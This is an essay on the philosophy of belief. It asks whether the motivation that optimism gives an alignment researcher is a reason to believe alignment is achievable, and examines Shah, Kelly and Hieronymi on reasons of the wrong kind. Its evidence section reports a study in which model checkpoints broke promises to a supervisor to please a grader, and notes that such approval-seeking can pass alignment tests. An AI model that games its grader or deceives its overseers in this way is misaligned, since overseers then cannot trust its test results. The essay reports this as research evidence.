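# Can the motivation a belief provides be a reason to believe that AI alignment is achievable?

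## The argument from motivation and the claims about alignment it might support

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including very capable ones, to pursue what their developers and users intend and to avoid serious harm. The problem arises because developers do not write a system's aims by hand. They train the system, first on large amounts of text and then on tasks where a person or a program scores its answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. That may be the aim the developers intended, or something that happened to accompany it in training, such as telling human scorers what they want to hear. Current methods reduce such failures but do not rule them out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, for the view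 that nobody can yet align such systems reliably and that existing techniques merely "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Work on a problem in that state can be discouraging, and some of the people who do it say that believing the problem can be solved keeps them going. From there it is a short step to an argument:

> Believing that alignment is achievable keeps me working on it. So I have a reason to believe that alignment is achievable.

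This is the argument from motivation. Its premise describes a motivational benefit, which is the good a belief does by keeping the person who holds it working. This psychological claim is probably true of some people. The difficulty lies in inferring the argument's conclusion from it.

People rarely state the argument that baldly. An Anthropic employee came close in *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, an essay from early 2023, writing that "despair is neither instrumentally nor terminally valuable", meaning that it is neither useful for anything else nor good in itself. The essay was meant to help "rebalance the emotional scales", but the writer did not go on to draw the argument's conclusion. A footnote limits the remark to a person's emotional relationship to the facts and adds that an accurate assessment of those facts is vital. Most of the essay's reasons for hope are ordinary evidence,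 such as better progress than the writer had expected in training language models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One reader was still suspicious and asked for a second list, of the truths left out because they did not further hope. The writer denied having composed the essay that way, and replied that hope is an attitude to the facts, "not a claim about the facts". The reader's suspicion was still reasonable, because someone can have good evidence for every item on a list and still have chosen the items for their effect on morale.

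People can have reasons for optimism about alignment that don't depend on the benefits of being optimistic. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2023 that his team's plan was "pretty likely going to work". One of his reasons was that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it, so people could hand much of the research to AI and check the results. He may be wrong about this, but whether he is depends on AI systems and the people who check them, not on how he feels.

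On the field's online forums, some contributors have complained that the word "optimist" conflates a cheerful, hopeful temperament with a low estimate of the risk. Because cheerfulness is a good trait, they argue, people come to think it is also good to hold the low estimate, when they should be working out whether the risk is in fact low. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* is by a writer who, in a reply defending hope, also called a 95% chance of human extinction within the writer's lifetime credible, so a person can be hopeful and still take a high estimate seriously.

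### A researcher and four things she might believe

Suppose a researcher puts the chance that alignment will be achieved at 30% and works on it 35 hours a week. She knows from experience that she would work 50 if she believed success was likely. The extra hours would be useful.

Her 30% is a credence, which is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Outright belief is taking a claim to be true rather than assigning it a probability. Most people believe outright that the Earth orbits the Sun and would find it odd to be asked for a figure. If the researcher comes to "believe success likely", her credence might rise from 0.3 to well above 0.5, or she might stop thinking in figures and believe outright that alignment will be achieved. The argument from motivation could support either change, as long as it led her to work more hours.

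It is less clear what exactly the argument would have her believe. At least four claims are in play:

- Alignment is tractable: further work makes a worthwhile difference to the chance of solving it.
- Alignment is achievable: some course of action open to people would bring it about, whether or not they take it.
- Alignment will be achieved.
- She will keep working on alignment, and her work will help.

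A problem can be tractable even when success is unlikely. If another thousand researchers would raise the chance of success from 5% to 8%, and failure could mean the end of humanity, most people would call that difference worthwhile. Success can also be likely when further work would add little. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a 2025 forum post, describes a safety researcher who was "pretty sure" that alignment would be solved by default, meaning in the ordinary course of AI development. Someone with that view may well doubt that further work on alignment makes much difference.

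According to the post, that researcher's listeners would ask whether he really put the chance above 99%, and then whether he shouldn't "just keep working for the sake of that 1% chance", moving from how likely something is to what he should do. The post's writer objected that a person whose top priority has just become perhaps a hundred times less important ought to notice, and worried that an atmosphere of urgency was distorting people's thinking. Here the pessimistic belief sustains effort, so pessimism can motivate as easily as optimism, depending on the person.

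A person who says "we can solve this" may mean that alignment is achievable or that it will be achieved, and the difference is easy to overlook. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic (reported by Nolan in September 2026), accused the company's staff of understanding the risks well while being "locked in a race to get there first". Someone who accepts that picture could think that alignment is achievable, because a slower and more careful course would produce aligned systems, but that it will probably not be achieved, because the companies will not take that course.

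A little arithmetic makes the relation exact. Count carrying on as at present as one course of action among others. Then alignment will be achieved only if some available course would achieve it and people take such a course, so

P(achieved) = P(achievable) × P(people take such a course, given that there is one).

The researcher's 0.3 could come from a credence of 0.6 that alignment is achievable, multiplied by a 0.5 chance that people do what it takes, or from 0.9 multiplied by one third. Her credence that alignment is achievable must be at least 0.3, but two colleagues who both say "30%" may still disagree a good deal about whether it is achievable.

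This matters for the argument from motivation, which is usually about whether alignment is achievable. The researcher might already be 90% confident that it is and still work only 35 hours, because to work 50 she would need to believe that success is likely. In her case, the extra hours would come from believing a stronger claim than the argument's conclusion.

The claim about her own work is true only if she keeps working and the work is of some use, and her persistence can't guarantee that it will be. The claim doesn't depend on what governments or rival companies do, and she could accept it while expecting the whole effort to fail.

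### Evidence that plainly bears on the matter

An evidential consideration is one that bears on whether the claim believed is true. Research in 2026 supplied such considerations on both sides.

On the encouraging side, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents did the work of alignment researchers. The researchers chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception (stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to two days.

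The score measures how much of the distance to perfection a method covers:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, has closed three quarters of the gap. The researchers measured each failure with three to five tests and combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left any one test unimproved. The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had trained. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reported that between 26% and 96% of the gap was closed, depending on the failure.

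The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. That comparison deserves little weight, since the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best result was selected from roughly 150 attempts. The choice of problems is a more serious limit. All ten failures come with a test, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research where nobody can easily check the answer. They also did not find out whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that parts of alignment are tractable, because cheap, brief work greatly reduced the measured failures. It is weaker evidence that alignment will be achieved in far more capable systems.

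The discouraging item concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. The trained model might want what its developers want, or it might aim at the grader's approval. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the two behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it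 to complete a coding task.

A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over training. On tests of coding style, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences, although the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Because these versions had no safety training, the percentages don't show how often a released model breaks promises. The mechanism still counts against optimism, because a model that aims at approval can do well on alignment tests for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to have trouble removing this habit, since such a model scores as well as an aligned one.

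The discouraging result also affects how reassuring the encouraging one is. If a model can score well by working out what the grader wants, then a closed gap on a test of deception is weaker evidence than it looks. This worry may not apply to the small, briefly trained models in the August experiment, but anyone who hopes to use the same approach on the strongest systems has to address it. One finding can strengthen or weaken another in this way, but the researcher's fifteen extra hours do neither. If a colleague raised the broken promises and she replied that she works harder when she feels hopeful, he would think she had changed the subject.

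Informed people have looked at evidence of this sort and still disagree widely. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the first anniversary of a book subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, while the researcher in the 2025 forum post expected alignment to come with little extra effort. The argument from motivation is tempting partly because of this disagreement. When the evidence leaves sensible people with such different estimates, it can seem harmless to choose one because believing it has good effects.

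### Reasons of the wrong kind

Philosophers have studied cases that look much like the researcher's. *Reasons Wrong and Right* (Sharadin 2016) compares two considerations in favour of believing that a concert begins at eight. One is a dim memory that last year's concert began at eight, and the other is that criminals will torture the believer's family unless he believes it. The memory is a weak reason but recognisably a reason for that belief. The threat seems to be a very strong reason, but it is odd because it has nothing to do with when the concert begins.

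Philosophers call considerations like the threat reasons of the wrong kind. Such reasons seem to favour having an attitude without bearing on what would make it appropriate. In the standard example, the reason is money. If a donor offered the researcher $10,000 to believe that alignment will be achieved, she would have something to gain from the belief but would learn nothing about AI. Attitudes other than belief can also have reasons of the wrong kind. Sharadin observes that Lara's generosity is a reason to admire her, whereas a payment from her benefactor for admiring her is a reason of the wrong kind. Someone could also be paid to fear something. So it explains little to say that the wrong kind of reasons for belief are those that do not bear on truth, since the same problem arises for attitudes where truth is not at issue.

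Sharadin mentions two marks of reasons of the right kind. It is generally easier to come to have an attitude for such reasons, as anyone can check by trying to believe something for money. They also bear on whether the attitude is rational as the sort of attitude it is. He cautions that a reason of the "wrong" kind can still be strong, since saving one's family from torture matters far more than being right about a concert. Similarly, the researcher's fifteen hours a week on a problem that may decide whether people survive is a considerable good, so any objection to her argument has to concern something other than the size of that good.

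The philosopher Mark Schroeder has proposed that reasons of the right kind are those shared by everyone engaged in having the attitude, just because they are engaged in it. Sharadin argues that this fails as a general theory. It still captures something true of this case. The results on broken promises bear on alignment for anyone who reads them, whereas only the researcher gains the fifteen hours by being optimistic. An accountant who became equally optimistic would do no more alignment research than before, and a colleague who works hardest when alarmed would gain hours from the opposite belief. If motivational benefits were reasons to believe, the researcher and her colleague would have reasons to believe contradictory things on the same evidence.

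The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished reasons by where they come from. Object-given reasons for a belief come from facts about what is believed, while state-given reasons come from facts about having the belief, such as the good that having it would do. The experiments of 2026 provide object-given reasons for and against optimism about alignment, and the donor's money would provide a state-given reason for it. Parfit doubted that such benefits are reasons for the belief, and preferred to treat them as reasons to want to have it and to bring it about if one can.

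In Parfit's distinction, money offered for a belief is clearly a reason that comes from the state of believing, since a bribe for believing that a concert begins at eight doesn't affect the concert. The researcher's hours may not fit the distinction so cleanly. That she would work 50 hours a week if she believed success likely is also a fact about the state of believing. But those hours would go into alignment, and two of the four claims she might believe, that alignment will be achieved and that her work will help, are partly about what people like her will do.

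Philosophers disagree about whether the motivational benefit of a belief is a reason to hold it. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief. Nishi Shah defends this view by appealing to how people decide what to believe, and Pamela Hieronymi reaches a related view from the idea that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. Pragmatists hold that at least some benefits of believing are reasons to believe, so on their view the motivational benefit may give the researcher a reason to be optimistic. The benefit might also bear on whether her belief is true. If her optimism adds fifteen hours a week to the work, and the work makes success slightly more probable, evidentialists have as much reason as pragmatists to ask whether those hours count as evidence.

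## Shah: to decide what to believe is to decide what is true

Suppose the researcher is deciding whether to believe that alignment will be achieved. She may start by considering the fifteen extra hours a week, but she will soon be thinking instead about whether cheap training methods would still work on much stronger systems, and whether the companies would slow down if they didn't. In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah (2006) argues that the best explanation of this familiar experience implies that only evidence can be a reason for belief.

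When we deliberate about whether to believe something, that question gives way to the question of whether it is true. Shah calls this transparency. Someone who wonders whether to believe that it is snowing looks outside, and once she sees the snow she has nothing left to decide. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), give the example of a president who asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction. A listener who asks whether to believe him has to consider whether Iraq has the weapons.

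Imagining and assuming don't work like this. A person can imagine winning an award just because it is pleasant. While planning next year's experiments, the researcher can assume that alignment will be achieved, even though she puts the chance at 30%.

Transparency concerns deciding what to believe, not finding out what one already believes. If the researcher suspected that she was gloomier than she admits, she could look for evidence of it in her own behaviour, perhaps including her short working week. But to decide what to believe about alignment, she needs evidence about alignment.

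### Moran and Foley on what transparency shows

Philosophers who agree about transparency can disagree about what follows from it. Richard Moran (1988) inferred directly from transparency that a person's reasons for adopting a belief "are restricted to reasons connected with the truth" of what she would believe. Foley's *Working without a net* (1993) treats rational belief as part of a general theory of rationality that also covers decision and action. As Shah reads Foley, whether something is a reason for belief depends on whether it serves the believer's ends. On this view, if a man's wife is having an affair but he would be better off believing her faithful, it would be irrational for him to believe in the affair, even if his evidence supports it.

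Foley knows that people don't deliberate in this way. He observes that if someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat, you may agree that you have a good economic reason to believe it, but the offer won't persuade you that it is. He concludes that thinking about such reasons is usually pointless because it has no effect, but he still counts them as reasons. On this view, the researcher has a strong reason to be optimistic but a psychological barrier stops her from acting on it, much as a patient may have a strong reason to swallow a tablet that makes him gag.

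Shah agrees with Moran's conclusion but thinks Moran reached it too quickly, because a fact about what moves people when they deliberate does not by itself settle what their reasons are. Shah also wants to avoid W. K. Clifford's nineteenth-century defence of evidentialism, which held that believing anything on insufficient evidence is a sin against mankind. William James answered Clifford with cases in which such a belief does no harm or even does some good, and the researcher's optimism could easily be another such case. Shah's argument does not depend on whether a belief does good or harm, so he can grant that her optimism would do a great deal of good.

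### The deliberative constraint

The missing step is a principle about reasons that Shah adapts from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It rests on the difference between there being a reason for someone to do something and her doing it for that reason. With transparency added, the argument for the case of belief runs as follows:

1. Something is a reason for a person to believe a claim only if it could be a reason for which she believes it.
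2. It could be a reason for which she believes the claim only if it could move her towards believing it by serving as a premise when she deliberates about whether to believe it.
3. So something is a reason for her to believe the claim only if it could move her in that way.
4. When she deliberates about whether to believe a claim, only considerations that she takes to bear on its truth can move her in that way.
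5. The benefits of believing a claim do not bear on its truth.
6. So the benefits of believing a claim are not reasons to believe it.

Line 3 is what Shah calls the deliberative constraint on reasons, and line 4 is transparency. "Could" means that no unalterable feature of the person's psychology prevents this. A reason does not have to enter anyone's actual thinking. If a colleague knew of the experiment on broken promises but never thought about it, the experiment could still be a reason for him to be less optimistic, because it could move him if he did.

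The case for the constraint is that reasons are supposed to guide people. Telling a man that he has a reason to repay a loan is advice only if he can be moved by that reason. But it can be true that it would be wonderful if he repaid it, whatever he is capable of. In Shah's example, it makes sense to tell someone that it would be wonderful if he jumped over the moon, but not that he has a reason to. Likewise, it may be wonderful if the researcher comes to believe that alignment will be achieved, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to believe it.

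The constraint still allows benefits to be reasons for action. The prospect of fifteen more hours of useful work can move the researcher to hire an assistant or rent a flat nearer the office, so it can be a reason for doing those things. It cannot be a reason for belief, because she cannot infer "this is true" from "I would work longer if I believed this".

Line 5 is secure for the donor's $10,000 but less secure for the hours, which might affect the chance of success. If they do, Shah's argument would not exclude them, but they would count only as evidence about that chance. The benefit of her working harder would still be no reason to believe anything.

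### The pragmatist's dilemma and the truth standard

A pragmatist like Foley will reject the deliberative constraint. If transparency is only an obstacle to believing for the right reasons, then a reason can be good even if nobody can believe anything for that reason. So Shah gives a further argument, a dilemma for pragmatists who accept transparency. If they accept the constraint, they have to give up pragmatism. If they reject it, they must explain transparency some other way, and Shah argues that the best explanation reintroduces the constraint.

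Any such explanation has to account for the fact that truth is the only thing that matters when we deliberate about what to believe. Shah proposes that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, by which a belief is correct if and only if what is believed is true. He also takes deliberation to be reasoning that aims at a result that meets the standards for results of that kind. To ask whether to believe that alignment will be achieved, the researcher has to think of the attitude she might end up with as a belief, and so as one that would be correct only if alignment will be achieved. Since her deliberation aims at a correct belief, it becomes an inquiry into whether alignment will be achieved. Assumptions and fantasies have no such standard, which is why she was free to assume success for planning purposes.

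According to Shah, the constraint follows because a reason for an attitude is a consideration that indicates whether the attitude would be correct by its own standards. Truth is the only standard for belief, so only evidence can be a reason for it. The husband's belief in his wife's faithfulness might be desirable in every way and still be incorrect.

Shah and Velleman explain that the standard forbids incorrect beliefs and merely permits correct ones, so it does not oblige anyone to believe every truth, however trivial. But a person who is deliberating about a particular claim has committed herself to believing it if it would be correct to. The standard does not apply directly to the researcher's 30%, because a credence of 0.3 is neither true nor false. A standard for credences would have to be something else, such as fit with the evidence. Transparency still applies to credences, though.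 When the researcher asks how confident to be, she finds herself asking how likely success is, and she can't move from 0.3 to 0.6 by thinking about her timesheet.

If Shah is right, the result holds for more than human beings. He has no reason to try out for the NBA, the American professional basketball league, because he lacks the physical abilities, but people who have them may have such a reason. If transparency were a limitation of that sort, creatures with different minds could have practical reasons to believe things. But if it comes from the concept of belief, any creature that asks itself whether to believe something is in the same position as we are. Shah gives the same answer to readers who suspect him of deriving what people ought to do from what they can do. On his account, the standard of truth excludes benefits, and we can't believe something for its benefits because we grasp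 that standard.

Shah considers an alternative explanation a pragmatist might offer, that everyone wants true beliefs, at least on matters where they want beliefs at all. An ordinary desire for truth would explain why we care about truth in deliberation, but other desires are sometimes stronger. The husband may want a quiet life more than he wants the truth, yet he can't settle whether his wife is faithful by thinking about his quiet life. To explain this, the desire for truth would have to override all others, and not everyone has a desire that strong. The researcher may well care more about human survival than about the accuracy of her own estimates, but transparency still holds for her.

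Another suggestion is that, as a matter of psychological fact, only evidence causes human beliefs, so a person who wants her deliberation to end in a belief would be wise to concentrate on evidence. Shah replies that this misdescribes the experience of deliberating, because people don't notice themselves making the inference it requires ("I will only end up believing this if I find that it is true, so I had better find out"). He made a similar point in *How Truth Governs Belief* (2003): if truth were an optional aim, we would need an extra premise, that believing the truth is good, to get from finding something true to settling whether to believe it. A pragmatist could answer that the inference is so obvious that it goes unnoticed. A more damaging objection to the suggestion is that evidence is not the only cause of belief. Wishful thinking and prejudice also affect what people believe, and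 we criticise people for it. If the pragmatist then says it is simply a fact that only evidence moves us within deliberation, he has restated transparency without explaining it.

Wald (2015), in *Transparency and Reasons for Belief*, challenges Shah's explanation, doubting that a norm could make anything impossible. Someone who accepts a norm against lying can still lie to spare a friend's feelings about a terrible haircut, and even someone who thinks the norm outweighs everything else can lie through weakness of will. Yet nobody, however weak-willed, manages to conclude that alignment will be achieved on the ground that it would be useful to think so. Wald therefore reverses the explanation and suggests that benefits fail to be reasons for belief because we can't believe on the basis of them. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, argue that a norm which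 merely permits true beliefs is too weak to explain this. Yamada, in *A New Argument for Evidentialism?*, argues that Shah begs the question when he ties reasons to correctness.

Wald's reversal would leave Shah without his reply to pragmatists who reject the deliberative constraint. He would have to rely on the claim that reasons must be able to guide people, and some pragmatists deny that a reason for belief must be able to lead directly to that belief. The argument from motivation would still fail, because the researcher's fifteen hours would still not be a reason for her to believe anything.

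### Influences on belief that Shah allows

Shah's transparency claim is about what a person can consciously treat as settling what to believe. It allows that influences she doesn't acknowledge can lead her to believe things her evidence doesn't support. Wald cites psychological studies of motivated reasoning, in which researchers gave people incentives to reach particular conclusions. The incentives made people more likely to reach those conclusions, but people got there by spending longer on the supporting evidence and searching their memories longer for instances that fitted.

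This could easily happen to the researcher. Knowing how much better she works when she is hopeful, she might linger over the encouraging experiment with AI agents and skim the one on broken promises. Her credence might drift from 0.3 to 0.4 as a result. Shah can accept this, and also that wishful thinking produces beliefs outside deliberation. He denies that she could reach 0.4 by deliberating with the hours as an acknowledged premise. If she noticed what had happened, she would presumably want to reread the paper she had skimmed.

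Shah and Velleman also allow that a person may have practical reasons for classing a thought she already has, and has to some extent checked, as a belief or as a working hypothesis that she goes on testing. If there seems to be a predator in the shadows, further checking could be dangerous, so it is sensible to settle on believing it. Someone who seems to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers, had better keep checking. Shah and Velleman also describe a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary and has to decide whether this is a belief or a fantasy that spurs her on in her work.

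The allowance does little to support the argument from motivation. It applies only to what a person already regards as true, so it could not take the researcher from 30% to a belief in success. Suppose, though, that she already thought alignment would be achieved. The practical considerations that Shah and Velleman have in mind are mainly the drawbacks of stopping or continuing the search for contrary evidence. If she is wrong and stops looking, the harm could be enormous, so in her case these considerations favour treating success as a hypothesis.

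### Pascal's wager and the pill

The best-known example of a practical argument for a belief is the wager of the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness and unbelievers suffer without end. If God does not exist, only finite goods are at stake. Let p be the probability that God exists. As long as p is greater than zero, the expected value of believing is

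p × (infinite gain) + (1 − p) × (some finite gain or loss),

which is infinite however small p is. So it is in a person's interest to believe. The wager has the same form as the argument from motivation, with a larger prize.

Shah considers Bob, whom Pascal's wager has convinced that believing in God would be in his interest. Bob is not yet convinced that God exists, and thinking more about the prize won't convince him. Pascal held that such a man already had reason to believe, and blamed his passions for the fact that he didn't. He advised him to behave like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came. Shah replies that Bob has reason only to acquire the belief, and goes through the ways Pascal's advice might work.

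The simplest is conditioning. Bob joins a religious community that rewards pious behaviour, and in time he comes to believe in God. The benefits produce the belief, but Bob could not use them as premises, since he knows that the community's rewards are not evidence of God. Something similar might happen to the researcher if she joined an office where colleagues applauded confident talk about alignment.

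The religious life might also put Bob in a position to learn something, as training and a microscope put a biologist in a position to learn about amoebae. William James suggested that God might make himself known only to people who approach him in a trusting spirit. If Bob then perceives God, his reason for believing is what he perceives, which is evidence. Similarly, hopefulness might lead the researcher into a promising line of work where she finds results that a gloomier person would never have looked for. Those results would then be her reason for optimism.

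Or Bob might learn nothing new but come to weigh his old evidence differently. After some years among believers, considerations he once thought weak seem strong to him. The believers have influenced his deliberation without his noticing, but he is still deliberating about what he sees as evidence. Someone who spends a year with optimists and then finds the same experiments more reassuring has changed her mind in this way.

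Finally, Shah imagines a pill that makes whoever takes it believe in God. Bob reasons from the wager to the conclusion that he ought to take the pill. His reasoning is good, but it produces only an intention to take the pill, and the pill produces the belief. The same is true in James's case if God causes the belief in Bob without giving him anything to perceive. The researcher could reason equally well from her fifteen hours to taking an optimism pill, but she would not have reasoned from them to the claim that alignment will be achieved.

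Shah adds a variation in which Bob thinks that, by a law of nature, whatever is good for him is probably true. Bob would then decide what to believe using facts about what is good for him, but he would be treating those facts as evidence. His mistake would be about what indicates truth, so he would not be believing for a practical reason.

Shah grants that if the question were which beliefs to bring about in oneself, "the pragmatist would win hands down". He knows of no compelling argument that truth is always more desirable than happiness or virtue. But a person answers that question by forming an intention or doing something, whereas she answers the question of what to believe by believing something. Because the questions are separate, nobody has to weigh evidence against benefits to answer either one. Shah also allows that people may speak loosely of "reasons for belief" when they mean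 that a belief would be good to have. If someone says she has a reason to believe that alignment is achievable because the belief keeps her going, and this is all she means, Shah has no objection. Whether she should cause herself to have the belief is a practical question.

### Kelly's test

Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, reaches much the same conclusion from a narrower starting point and offers a way to check it. He holds that a consideration can make a belief rational only if the person bases the belief on it. It isn't enough that the consideration helped lead her to the belief. Suppose a man hears that Smith has won the lottery and drives over to congratulate him and ask for money. He arrives to find that Smith lives in a mansion and has been rich all along. When Smith tells him that the lottery story is false, he still believes that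 Smith is rich. He would never have come to believe this without the story, but his belief is not based on it.

This suggests testing whether the belief disappears when the consideration is removed. Kelly applies the test to an agnostic who follows Pascal's advice and becomes a sincere believer. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power, which makes believing much worse for her than not believing. Even when she recognizes this, she will typically still believe in God. If the despot had seized power while she was still trying to acquire the belief, she would have stopped trying. Considerations of benefit were therefore her basis for trying to believe, but never for the belief itself.

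The researcher's case is similar. Suppose that a year among optimists raises her credence in success to 0.7 and her working week to 50 hours. Then her funding ends, and she takes a job in insurance, where her opinion of alignment doesn't affect how hard she works. Her optimism no longer has that benefit, but her credence would hardly drop back to 0.3 when she left. If she learned instead that the encouraging experiments rested on faulty data, she would lower her estimate, at least if she were thinking clearly. And if the funding had ended halfway through her year among the optimists, she might well have stopped trying to become more hopeful, as the agnostic gave up her own project.

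For Kelly, whether a benefit can be a reason for a belief depends on whether a person could hold the belief on the basis of that benefit. He doesn't think the problem is just that benefits affect beliefs indirectly, through things people do. A parent can get a young child into a good university only indirectly, by saving every month and helping with schoolwork for years, but the child's welfare is still the parent's reason for doing it. Kelly also distinguishes believing something for the benefits of the belief from wishful thinking, which is roughly believing something because things would be better if it were true. A person who believes that alignment will be achieved because the alternative is too terrible is a wishful thinker in this sense. The argument from motivation appeals instead to the good of holding the belief, which the researcher would get even if the belief were false.

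The same is true of other attitudes. Kelly imagines that he would waste fewer opportunities in future if he regretted wasting the last one. A girlfriend who wanted him to feel that regret would vividly describe what he had missed rather than tell him how useful regret would be. Similarly, a colleague who wanted the researcher to be more hopeful would do best to show her some good results.

The test is suggestive but not conclusive. Kelly says that a belief will disappear when its basis does only if all else is equal, and people often forget why they came to believe something, so a belief can outlast its original grounds. He offers no analysis of what basing is, and he claims only to have shifted the burden of argument onto those who think that benefits can make a belief rational. He says he has no confident answer to why people can base actions on benefits but not beliefs, but he hypothesizes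 that this is part of what distinguishes a belief from an action.

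## Hieronymi: a reason is a consideration that bears on a question

Kelly was unsure why people can act for the sake of a benefit but cannot believe for the sake of one. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Pamela Hieronymi (2005) provides the basis for an answer without relying on Shah's principle that a reason must be able to move the person who has it. She thinks philosophers have been working with the wrong account of what a reason is.

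On the usual account, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. Suppose that a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler did it. You don't think he did, and you are a terrible liar, so you can save your life only by coming to believe it. The butler's desire for revenge counts in favour of believing that he did it, and so does the fact that believing it would save your life. Both are therefore reasons to believe it on this account, but the account doesn't explain why the second seems to be of the wrong kind.

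Saying that only evidence makes a belief rational or justified doesn't solve the problem. If a reason is anything that counts in favour, then a person who believes in the butler's guilt in order to stay alive has an excellent reason for the belief, and is in that sense justified. This is plainly the wrong kind of justification, but explaining why requires the very distinction we were trying to explain. Hieronymi also points out that usefulness is a good reason for some attitudes. If supposing something would advance an argument, that is a reason to suppose it. We would still need to explain why the fact that a belief would advance my career isn't a reason to believe it.

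Her own account begins with the point that no fact is a reason by itself. The fact that her office is on the third floor could be a reason to take the lift, the reason the room is warm or the reason her students don't visit. A fact becomes a reason by standing in some relation, usually taken to be a relation to an action or an attitude. Hieronymi thinks this overlooks what reasons are for. A reason is part of a piece of reasoning, people reason to reach a conclusion, and they need to do so only when the conclusion is unknown or in doubt. So she proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question.

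### Two questions about one belief

Let p be any claim. A consideration can count in favour of believing p by bearing on either of two questions:

- whether p is true;
- whether the belief that p would be good to have.

Hieronymi calls considerations that bear on the first question content-related reasons, and those that bear on the second attitude-related reasons. The labels come from the philosopher Christian Piller and correspond to Parfit's object-given and state-given reasons. Parfit and Piller had said only that the first kind of reason concerns what a person believes and the second concerns her believing it. Asking which question a consideration bears on makes the distinction more exact.

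The same fact can bear both on whether a belief is true and on whether it is useful to hold. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, imagines that it is Friday and she has an exam on Wednesday. The fact that it is only Friday makes it more likely that she will do well, since she has time to study. It also makes it useful to believe that she will do well, since she would like to enjoy her weekend without worrying. The fact therefore gives her two reasons for the belief, and she could accept either while rejecting the other.

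In other cases, the answer to one question bears on the other. True beliefs are often useful, so evidence that p is true may also show that believing p would be useful. Less obviously, the usefulness of a belief can be evidence that it is true. An artificial example is the belief "this very belief is good to have". Hieronymi describes a more natural one in a footnote.

You are interviewing people to run a propaganda campaign. During one interview, you think how good it would be to believe that this candidate is the best person for the job. In the version in *Controlling Attitudes*, the job is an advertising campaign, and you feel that you would seem younger and sexier if you believed it. Ordinarily, the benefit of believing this would have no bearing on whether she was qualified. But then you realise that she produced this effect by the way she conducted the interview. You are hiring someone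 to make people want to believe things, so the fact that it would be good to believe that she will run the campaign well is a reason to think that she will.

The benefit counts as evidence here because of its source. If the belief were attractive only because the candidate was your employer's niece, holding it would benefit you just as much, but the benefit would not be evidence of her talents. So we can't identify reasons of the wrong kind simply by rejecting every reason that mentions the benefits of believing. Hieronymi's account excludes benefits only when they have no bearing on whether the belief is true.

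### Settling a question and having a belief

The two sorts of reason overlap, so Hieronymi needs another distinction to separate the right kind from the wrong kind. She finds it in what happens when a person is convinced. If you find the evidence against the butler convincing, you have settled the question of whether he did it. You need do nothing more to believe that he did, because settling the question amounts to having the belief.

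Now suppose the mob's threat leaves you certain that believing in the butler's guilt would save your life. You have settled a question and formed a belief, but the belief is that it would be good to believe he did it. This is a second-order belief, a belief about another belief. You may also want to believe he did it, or intend to make yourself believe it. Yet you can be in all these states and still think he is innocent, which is the terrible liar's predicament.

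For Hieronymi, having an attitude amounts to settling a question. A constitutive reason for the attitude, which is the right kind of reason, is a consideration that the person takes to bear on that question. Any other consideration in the attitude's favour is an extrinsic reason, the wrong kind, which shows that the attitude would be good to have but doesn't bear on the question. The mob's threat is an extrinsic reason for believing that the butler did it, but a constitutive reason for believing that it would be good to believe this.

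Hieronymi thinks that anyone who has concluded that the butler did it also believes that he did, since someone who still doesn't believe it hasn't really found the evidence convincing. She equates settling the question with believing the answer because both expose a person to the same demands. In either case, others can ask what shows that the butler did it, and can criticise you if your answer is poor. If you think only that the belief would be good to have, you must defend that claim instead, and you can defend it very well by citing the mob's threat. This account doesn't require every belief to have begun in reasoning. People forget their reasons, and some beliefs never had any, but the believer still has to answer for the claim.

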